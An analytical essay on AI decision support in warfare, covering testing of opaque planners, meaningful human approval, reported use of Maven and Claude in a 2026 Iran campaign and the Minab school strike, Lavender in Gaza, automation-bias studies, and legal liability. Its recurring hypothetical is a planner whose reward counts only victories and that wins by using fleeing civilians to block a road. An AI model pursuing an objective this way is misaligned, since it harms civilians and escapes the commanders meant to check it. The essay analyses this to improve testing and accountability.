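Julie Obenauer Motley, an analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explains in Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* why testing is difficult even for simpler systems. A machine that works perfectly in clear weather and fails every time in fog would score 90% if 10% of its tests took place in fog. An operator told only that the machine is 90% accurate might expect one failure in ten on any given day, but its accuracy would fall to 60% in a month when 40% of missions met fog, and to zero on a foggy day. If she knew about the problem, she could leave the machine on the ground in fog, so knowing where the failures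 occur is much more useful than knowing the average.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions that a human-machine team might face. Ten conditions with three settings each, such as light, moderate and heavy rain, give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The people in the team add more variation, and Brookings points out that good results for each member do not guarantee good results for the team. If the machine keeps learning in service, old test results may no longer apply.

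Even a success can be misleading. In another of Motley's examples, a machine confuses two buildings and picks the wrong one for an airstrike, but enemy fighters happen to be in that one too. The operators record a hit and may never learn of the mistake. In the road case, the army might likewise record a victory and never find out about the civilians on the road.

Motley thinks that complex models tend to be more accurate but harder to explain, so armies have to decide whether accuracy or ease of explanation matters more. That may be true of the models, but a staff can learn a good deal about a plan by testing it, however complex the model that produced it.

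### What the staff could check in the road case

The staff in the road case do not know why the plan wins 90 of 100 simulated battles, but they can simulate more battles and change the plan or the conditions.

The staff could begin by testing each part of the plan separately. Suppose the plan wins 71 battles in 100 when they cut the power and send the battalion forward, but only 48 when they leave the power on. Most of the advantage comes from the power cut. That should surprise the staff if the enemy does not depend on the district's electricity, and they would have to ask what else the power cut does.

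The staff could probably learn how the plan works from the simulator's records. The plan wins because civilians block the enemy's road, so the simulator must track where civilians go. The staff could compare the battles the plan won with the ones it lost. If the road was full of civilians in nearly all of the victories and clear in nearly all of the defeats, they would have a good idea of how the plan worked without looking inside the planner.

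To confirm it, they could run another 100 battles in which the residents stay at home. If the plan won only 45, its true win rate under those conditions would be between about 35% and 55%. That is far below the 83–94% range for the original plan, so chance could not explain the difference.

The staff would then know to check whether the residents would really leave, and by that road. Local officials might know what people did in earlier power cuts, and drones could show whether the road was passable. These checks would also help the commander estimate the chance that the simulator is wrong about something the plan depends on.

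The staff could measure the harm to civilians in a similar way, by counting civilian deaths in each battle and comparing the total with that of the next-best plan. They should first check what can kill a civilian in the simulator. If simulated shells harm only soldiers, a count of zero is meaningless, and someone would have to estimate the deaths from the number of people on the road and the weapons both sides would be firing nearby.

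All these tests still depend on someone thinking of them. A standard checklist covering where civilians would be, and what would happen if they did something else, would help with this danger but not with dangers that no one had listed.

An army could use the method that exposed KataGo's blind spot by training a program to command the simulated enemy and rewarding it only for defeating this plan. The program might soon find that the enemy can win by driving the crowd off the road with gunfire. The staff would then learn that the plan depended on a crowd of civilians, even if nobody on the staff had thought to ask where the residents would go.

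## Whether human approval amounts to control in war

The tests the staff could run in the road case would not help a commander who had to sign within a minute or was not free to refuse. Approval amounts to control only if the officer would probably have withheld it from a bad recommendation. To do so, the officer needs some information from sources other than the machine, time to examine it, the competence to spot a mistake, and enough standing to refuse without ruining their career. These conditions apply the idea of meaningful human control to a single approval.

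An army could measure how much control its approving officers have by comparing g, the share of bad recommendations an officer refuses, with f, the share of good ones she refuses. If she refuses 5% of each, then g − f = 0 and her refusals are no better than random ones, even though they may make her look independent. Airports test their X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to real luggage scans. A headquarters could similarly add known mistakes to the queue of proposed targets and count how many its officers catch.

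How much time an officer needs depends on what the officer can see. In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were a bridegroom's brothers celebrating the wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he might have learned more from seeing the man's face than an officer would learn in an hour from one line in a list of targets.

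Control does not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. That seems right, because he could have held fire, even though he had good reasons not to. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome, but he would not let it make the decision.

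### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven, built by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days.

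Accounts of what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes its job as scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder credits it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) summarises reporting by The Washington Post (2026) that Maven, which Claude partly powered, suggested targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them. Maven also contains other software, so evidence about Maven does not always apply to Claude.

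People approved the strikes, at least formally. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Former officials told Albergotti that a fixed site such as a naval base would normally come from a list that the military had built over decades and its lawyers had scrutinised. Reviewers would check it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. By their account, AI is mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets.

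### Minutes per target

War on the Rocks takes the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours and works out that it left about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be true if one person reviewed every target, one after another, without sleeping. More generally, the time for each review in minutes is

t = 60kh / (rN)

where k is the number of reviewers, h is the hours each of them works, r is how many reviewers must examine each target, and N is the number of targets. The 20 reviewers in this table are an invented figure:

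| Reviewers | Hours each | Reviews per target | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 12 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 24, over two days | 1 | 28.8 |

The table treats each strike as a separate target, although several strikes may hit one target. Depending on staffing, reviewers could have rubber-stamped the same 1,000 strikes or checked them fairly carefully. The 86-second figure therefore describes the pace of the campaign, not how long anyone spent on review.

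An average can also hide large differences in how long reviewers spend on each target. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours have 14,400 minutes between them. If they spent two minutes on each of 900 fixed sites, they would have more than two hours for each of the other 100 targets. Something like this may have happened before the war. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites unverified.

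### The school in Minab

One of the buildings hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the same compound. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It also had its own website.

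Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Military investigators reached the preliminary view that American forces were probably responsible, but by July the administration had not directly accepted blame.

Information about the military's internal errors comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. In March, CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited sources who said Central Command had created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's "target coding" still labelled the school as a military target, according to The New York Times. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders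 ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* explains that the analyst's note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the database that officers used to build the strike list.

The most serious allegation is that, when approving the strikes, senior commanders disregarded warnings in the databases that some of the Iranian records were badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that sources told CNN this, and that two of them said the reason was "expediency". The Pentagon has not confirmed it.

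AI's part is much less clear. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target lists and argued that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the school. A former senior defence official also warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that a Bloomberg investigation found in October that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also attributes to Bloomberg a finding that Maven recommended the site. That claim needs better confirmation because it does not appear in the Bloomberg article in The Straits Times.

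These accounts may be compatible. Maven could have ranked a site that people had put on a list years earlier, and officers could then have taken its ranking as a sign that someone had checked it. Old databases and AI are also hard to separate here, because MARS, one of the two databases that held the outdated records, is itself AI-powered. Nobody has yet published the evidence that would settle the matter, such as what Maven displayed about the site, whether it passed on the warnings, and how long anyone looked at the site.

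An official investigator from outside Central Command reportedly submitted findings in April. According to Cohen, Central Command then kept the report, and by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a strike of this kind. One official said the investigation had replaced that review, and that failures going back years had caused the delay. In mid-October the Pentagon still described the investigation as continuing, while other officials said it had been almost complete for months. Advisers to the defence secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing the investigation, so the deadline may never take effect if the investigation stays open.

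If the reporting is right, the commanders at Minab had a good deal of control. They had time, because the school had been separate from the base for about ten years and the military chose when to start the war. They were competent to understand a warning that a record was old. They had the authority to remove a target or to delay a strike until someone checked it. They lacked the analyst's note, but the warnings gave them a reason to look for it. The reviewers below them may have had far less control, especially if their superiors had made it clear that speed came first.

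### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system, which Layton cites as a sign of drift towards attrition, is a clearer case of hurried review, if the published account is accurate. For *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who described software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army had earlier checked a sample and found the system was right about 90% of the time.

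The Israeli army disputes this account. It denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't tell which version is right, partly because officers may not carry out the careful examination that an army requires.

If the officers' figures are right, spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Twenty officers could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in about 19 working days. The army was under pressure to produce targets quickly, but it could have reviewed each name for fifteen times as long, so the shortage of time was at least partly a choice.

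More time would not have helped much if the officers kept making the same check. If 10% of the names were wrong, there were about 3,700 mistakes among the 37,000. Confirming that a target is a man catches only the mistakes in which the target is a woman. A policeman or male aid worker whose phone calls resembled a militant's would pass this check. An officer would need the evidence behind the score, and another source to compare it with, to find that kind of error.

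### Experiments on following the machine

The Gaza and Minab reports come from people who have reasons to blame the software or one another. Experiments on automation bias avoid that problem, but they take place in conditions very different from those of war.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' answers also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

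These results bear on what competence an approving officer needs. A one-day course on a new targeting system might move officers from healthy suspicion to misplaced trust, and a confident introduction from the manufacturer could make that worse. But the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI rather than testing the effect of training.

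In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school tested people on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to give some wrong answers. When it was wrong, people followed it about three-quarters of the time, according to Gupta, and the assistant made them more confident even when it misled them. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a wrong answer instead of overriding it.

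Tripling the odds is not the same as tripling the probability. If people follow a wrong answer 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. Tripling them gives 9 to 1, or 90%. On those figures, the share of wrong answers that people caught would fall from 25% to 10%, so g would drop by more than half. (This assumes that the 75% also describes people who had no time limit.)

Thirty seconds is longer than the 20 seconds that officers reportedly spent on a name from Lavender. The puzzles were also easier to check than a target, because everything a participant needed was on the screen. But no one could die from a wrong answer, and trained officers may be more careful when lives are at stake. The July 2025 wargame, in which a player deferred to a flawed plan, gives little reason to expect that they would be.

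Americans for Responsible Innovation, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defences against incoming threats. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack on an obviously wrong target, such as an airliner, but it is too short to find out whether a naval building has become a school. For planned strikes, a rule about what someone has to check would do more good than a minimum time.

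### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held the hearing that opened with Ellison's story. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. According to Military Times, she wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

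Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He would also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, so an officer who has seen one handle a case well may still know little about how it will handle the next.

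Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against blaming AI for every problem. If commanders decide beforehand how many civilian deaths they will accept, the machine works within a limit that people set. Mysyshyn made the related point that AI would not correct the assumption, built into some systems, that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. Giving the approving officer more time would not correct it either if the officer shared the assumption or had orders to apply it.

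Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA noted that the military itself has limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians. Feldstein asked whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require.

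The Pentagon has meanwhile weakened its civilian-harm programme, which might collect such data. A review by the Pentagon's inspector general, released in May 2026, found that the programme had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that the administration had eliminated about 90% of the programme. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later replaced a few of them. Their job was to ask where civilians were, so the cuts removed information and time that an approving officer could not easily replace.

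### Whether AI gives people more time to judge

Advocates argue that AI could improve human control. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) rejects both the idea that a person in the loop makes a system safe and the belief that the machine is the main danger. Software can take over technical detail and leave officers more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. Sometimes a person should not intervene. F/A-18 pilots taking off from American aircraft carriers keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the flight computer handles it more safely than they can, but they are still responsible for the aircraft.

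The launch is a favourable example because it happens in much the same way thousands of times and engineers can measure the results, but the list of targets for the first day of a war has no comparable record. Kahn's broader argument is more persuasive, because armies can train their users, test their systems and write binding procedures to a degree few companies can.

Minab illustrates what AI could add. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones and flag a new wall or playground, and an internet search would have turned up the school. War on the Rocks proposes a further safeguard, an AI that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a commander sees it. Such a system might have identified the sports field and pink walls as unusual for a naval base.

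A person had already noticed the changes at Minab, and the databases already displayed warnings that records were old. Another warning would have helped only if commanders had taken it more seriously than the ones they reportedly ignored. A stronger safeguard would block a strike on any site with an outdated record until a named officer had verified the record again. Commanders would dislike the delay and would need a way to override the block in an emergency, but they could no longer ignore a warning unnoticed.

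Whether AI gives officers more time for judgement also depends on how an army uses the time saved. Suppose preparing a target takes an hour without AI and ten minutes with it. Without AI, twenty officers working 12 hours could prepare 240 targets. With it, they could prepare the same 240 and spend 50 minutes reviewing each, or prepare 1,440 and have no time to review any. An army that judges its software by the number of targets it produces will probably choose to prepare more targets, and the Department of War's slogan that "speed wins" encourages that choice.

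### What the failures mean for responsibility

The failures reported from these wars are fairly ordinary. They involve old records, a note in the wrong database, warnings that commanders set aside and checks that lasted seconds. None involves the kind of plan that worries Hill and Blair, one beyond human understanding. At Minab, an officer needed to understand only that the building was a school.

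This evidence is limited because armies have mainly used AI to find and rank targets, so it has had little opportunity to produce a campaign plan that people do not understand. Failures caused by such a plan would also be harder to recognise. Journalists can find a destroyed school on a satellite image, but they would struggle to show that a machine's odd priorities had lengthened a war. No one has shown that such failures have killed people so far, but they may become more common as planning systems improve.

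The reported facts give little support to the view that no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias and Sparrow argue from cases in which people could not have predicted what a machine would do. Anyone who approves a strike using a ten-year-old record can predict that the building may have changed hands, a risk specific enough to check. If new evidence showed that Maven's display had hidden the warnings from the commanders, the commanders would have a much better excuse, and the people who designed or approved the display would bear more responsibility.

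Simpson and Müller would ask whether the risk to civilians was as low as technically feasible. At Minab it was not, because someone could have checked the site with a search engine. The deaths therefore can't count as part of a tolerated failure rate, even if Maven's overall record turned out to be better than a human staff's. Prior control fits the case particularly well, since most of the mistakes happened weeks or years before the strike. To stop the missile in flight, someone would have had to know what the database had left out.

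Wood's handlers would have been useful too, but only if they had been responsible for the data as well as the software. A handler who knew Maven thoroughly but never asked how old its records were would have missed the problem. Under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, a senior leader who had signed for the campaign's AI-assisted strikes would now have to answer for the school without waiting for investigators to decide how much Maven contributed. That is an advantage, given how long the investigation has taken.

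The practical danger at Minab is a gap in accountability, which institutions can create even when many people deserve blame. Futurism reported that officials told The New York Times the bombing was ultimately "human error", regardless of how the military had selected the target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also believes that a human made the final decision. Both statements are probably true, but neither identifies the person involved. President Trump said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

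An inquiry that looked for the person nearest the mistake might blame the analyst whose 2019 note never reached the main database. The only person known to have noticed the school would then become a crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the commanders who reportedly set the warnings aside and who, unlike the analyst, had the power to cancel a strike.

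## Whom the law can hold liable

An inquiry can blame whoever was nearest the mistake, but prosecutors must prove every element of an offence against a particular person. Civil claims and cases before international tribunals have their own required elements. In the road case, most legal routes to liability fail because an element is missing, though not always the same one.

Two treaties matter most. The Rome Statute set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, regulates how armies attack. Britain and Australia have joined both. The United States has joined neither, although it accepts some of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. We assume that the commander's country has joined both.

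### The commander as perpetrator

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The commander meant to cut the power, but did not mean to kill civilians and was not aware that they would die.

The obvious charge is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It fails because the commander lacked that knowledge. The crime of using civilians as shields, also in the Statute, fits the plan better. The ICC's official list of elements extends it to anyone who takes advantage of where civilians are in order to "shield, favour or impede military operations", and a crowd that blocks the enemy's road impedes a military operation. An officer who found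 out how the plan worked and approved it because of the crowd could face this charge, but the commander in the road case did not know there would be a crowd.

The simulator tests that would show the staff how the plan works would also give the commander the knowledge that a prosecutor currently cannot prove, so an unscrupulous commander has a reason not to run them. British and American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Rome Statute has no express rule on it.

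Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for liability. In the 2007 case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, an ICC pre-trial chamber held that a person could be liable for knowingly accepting a substantial risk. Another chamber rejected this in 2009, and in 2014 the ICC's appeals judges required virtual certainty. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, treated reckless attacks on civilians as wilful.

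Suppose the commander had thought there was a 30% chance that hundreds of residents would die, and had gone ahead without a good reason. The ICC would probably acquit, since 30% is far from the virtual certainty it requires, while a court that followed the Yugoslavia tribunal might convict. This disagreement doesn't matter if the commander was unaware of the danger, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and the commander would have been negligent at most.

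The official who issued the planner to the whole army is no easier to convict, because the crime of disproportionate attack requires knowledge about the attack in question. The official may be almost certain that the planner will eventually cause unexpected deaths, but knows nothing about this district.

### Why a planner is not a subordinate

Command responsibility is the legal liability of a superior for crimes of subordinates that the superior should have prevented or punished. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor has to show that:

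1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime that the ICC can try;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it to the authorities;
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

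"Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's. It would suit the road case well, since the complaint against the commander is that a careful officer would have asked about the residents. But the charge fails at its first element, which is that a subordinate committed a crime. The ICC can try only human beings, and a planner has no intent in the sense that the law requires, so it cannot commit a crime. The soldiers who cut the power committed none either. The general above the commander is protected for the same reason, because Article 28 makes the general liable only if the commander or someone else below the general committed a crime.

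A sympathetic court could interpret "forces" to include software, but there would still be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible and no offender whom the commander could have punished. If lawmakers dropped those two requirements for machines, they would in effect create a new offence of negligently using dangerous software. It would be clearer to legislate that offence explicitly.

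American courts-martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for mere negligence. To convict a commander who failed to ask where residents would go, the prosecutor would have to show that the commander had a duty to ask and knew, or reasonably should have known, of that duty. The case would therefore depend heavily on whether the army had told its officers what to ask.

### What a reasonable commander has to ask

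Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations and adds specific duties for those who plan or decide on an attack. An attack means an act of violence, so bombing a substation counts as one. Lawyers disagree about whether switching off the same substation by computer is an attack, but the general duty of care applies either way.

The law judges commanders by what a reasonable person in their position would have done with the information available. For an opaque recommendation, Article 57 seems to require answers to at least these questions:

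- What have people verified about the target without relying on the machine?
- How many civilians does the staff expect to be casualties, including from indirect effects, and what is the estimate based on?
- Would another plan bring a similar advantage with less danger to them?
- What new information should make the commander stop?

None of these requires anyone to explain a neural network. The road case is legally weakest on the second. Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage, but the planner's record in simulation measured only the advantage, so the commander had no estimate of harm to weigh against it. Approving the plan on that basis would probably breach Article 57, even if the commander had a perfect explanation of how the planner won.

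Opacity makes the duty more demanding in one respect. If the staff do not know why cutting the power wins battles, they cannot rule out that it works through its effect on civilians.

Article 57 requires only what is feasible, which depends on the time available. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI system has recommended. The target is one of seven on a list, and the screen displays a confidence of 0.94. A legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article proposes that the officer run through five questions, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. The best of the five is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

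The confidence figure needs questions too. If it means that 94% of such identifications are right, and the other six targets on the list have the same score and independent errors, the chance that at least one of the seven is wrong is

1 − 0.94⁷ ≈ 0.35

The figure also tells the commander nothing about who else is in the building.

If headquarters itself chose the ninety-second deadline, the people who set it were planning an attack, so Article 57 binds them too. Nothing in the road case suggests that a decision about a district and a battalion had to be made that fast.

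A breach of Article 57 can lead to disciplinary action against an officer and can make the state responsible, but it is not in itself a war crime.

### Reviewing advice as if it were a weapon

Under Article 36 of the same Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A planning system that cannot fire anything is hardly a weapon in the ordinary sense, but it might be part of a means or method of warfare because it changes how an army fights.

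A sensible test for whether software needs a review would be whether its output normally affects what soldiers attack, or how. This would cover a program that chooses which district loses its power, but not one that orders spare parts. If calling a system's output "advice" were enough to exempt it, an army could avoid reviewing almost any system by adding an approval button.

Systems that change after the review raise a further problem, because lawyers can examine only the version they are given. The Cove draws on work by Klaudia Klonowska and Damian Copeland, who study legal reviews of military AI, and proposes a new review whenever someone updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. This would be hard to do at the pace the Department of War wants. If a review took three months and a new model entered service 30 days after its release, soldiers would use each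 model for two months before its review was finished. An army could instead approve a fixed version and a list of permitted changes, and repeat the review only when a change went beyond the list.

The planner in the road case may not have changed since its training. A review would have helped only if the reviewers had asked what the reward left out. Reviewers who looked at a sample of ordinary plans might have found nothing unlawful and approved the planner. Even if the state had skipped the review, that would not make any engineer or officer personally liable. Most states keep their reviews secret, so the families might never learn whether a review took place.

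### The state as defendant

A state can be held responsible without proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy in the road case because soldiers cut the power on an officer's orders, and Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The families' government would have to show that the army as a whole failed to take constant care, but not which officer was at fault. The missing estimate of civilian harm is good evidence of that failure. By the same reasoning, the United States could be responsible for failing to verify the school in Minab, whatever Maven contributed.

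A state can be held liable even if no individual is guilty, but only if a rule was broken. In the radio transmitter case, no one could have foreseen the deaths, so the army may have taken every feasible precaution. If it did, the state would owe nothing.

The families would also struggle to find a court. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and foreign governments are usually immune from suits in national courts. In 1989, Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over the airliner that USS Vincennes had shot down. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families had waited nearly eight years, and no judge ever decided whether the crew or the ship's software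 was at fault.

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would have committed a war crime. She proposes that the state that used the weapon should be liable for such a "war tort", much as employers and manufacturers came to be liable for industrial accidents. In a 2022 article, she argues that states should also pay for civilian harm caused by lawful acts in war.

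The earlier proposal concerns autonomous weapons, so it would not cover a planner whose advice a commander approves. The later one would cover the road case, and even the radio transmitter, because it bases liability on the harm and not on how the army made its decision. The families would not have to prove anything about the planner's reward.

The families would still have to prove who caused the deaths. If enemy shells killed people on the blocked road, each army could tell the families to claim from the other. Payments may also do little to deter a rich country, since 200 deaths at $1 million each would cost about as much as two modern fighter jets. But changing the planner's reward would cost far less, so even modest payments might persuade an army to fix the fault. The greater difficulty is getting states to agree to the scheme, because those that expect to do most of the bombing would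 expect to pay the most.

### The companies that build the planner

If a court accepted that the software was a product, the families could sue the builder under product liability without proving that anyone at the company was careless. Whether software counts as a product is not settled everywhere. Many American courts call a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. The families have a strong argument under that test, because the builder could have used a reward that penalised civilian deaths.

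A builder that works for the US military has an unusually good defence. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned, and his family argued that he could not get out because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

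1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Nobody designed the planner's rule linking a dark district to a blocked road, so officials had no drawing of it to approve, as they would for a hatch. If army officials examined the reward and chose to count only victories, the defect was a government decision and the defence should succeed. If they only ordered software that wins battles and left the reward to the builder, they seem to have approved no precise specification, and the defence should fail at the first element. No court seems to have decided such a case.

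The third element covers only dangers that the contractor knew about. Perversely, a contractor has to give more warnings the more carefully it investigates its own planner, and has nothing to disclose if it never tested for harm to civilians.

Foreign families would probably lose before a court considered any of this. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law does not allow such suits over combat activities. The court read this bar to cover cases where the military hits the wrong target. Families of the dead in the road case would face the same obstacle in an American court.

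### Anthropic, the Pentagon and a supplier's say over use

A supplier that cannot control how an army uses its software has some reason to resist liability for the results. In 2026, a dispute over how much control a supplier can keep reached the American courts.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's policy that suppliers should accept "any lawful use". On 27 February, a day before the Iran campaign began, the administration announced that it would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Formal orders in March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

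Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a federal court in California set aside one designation on 27 August. The law behind that designation defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the judge held that enforcing contractual limits in good faith did not qualify. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US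 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that "manipulate" should mean hostile or deceptive conduct because it appears next to words such as "sabotage".

The Washington ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request in a brief, warning that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,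 thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

For now, the government can stop buying from a supplier that builds unwanted limits into its model, and can bar its contractors from using that model in Pentagon work. Neither court decided who is liable when a model contributes to a wrongful death. Decision support, which is all the planner provides, was not one of the two uses in dispute.

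The Washington majority's reasoning could still affect the planner's design. Suppose a builder trained the planner to refuse any plan that depends on civilians fleeing, and the department thought some of those plans were lawful. On the majority's reading, the refusal might count as manipulation. The builder could avoid this by writing the limit into the agreed specification, but it would then need the department's consent to make the planner safer. Including the limit in the specification would also help the builder's defence under *Boyle*.

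The government would have decided to use the planner in this district, but accepting "any lawful use" does not make every defect the government's fault, because the builder would still have chosen the reward.

### Following what passed between person and machine

Most of these routes examine one party at a time. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that this suits human-machine teams badly and that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted. The two exchange information, so each affects what the other perceives, and it can become unclear which of them made a decision. Walker-Munro and Assaad do not think that having a human in the loop settles who is liable.

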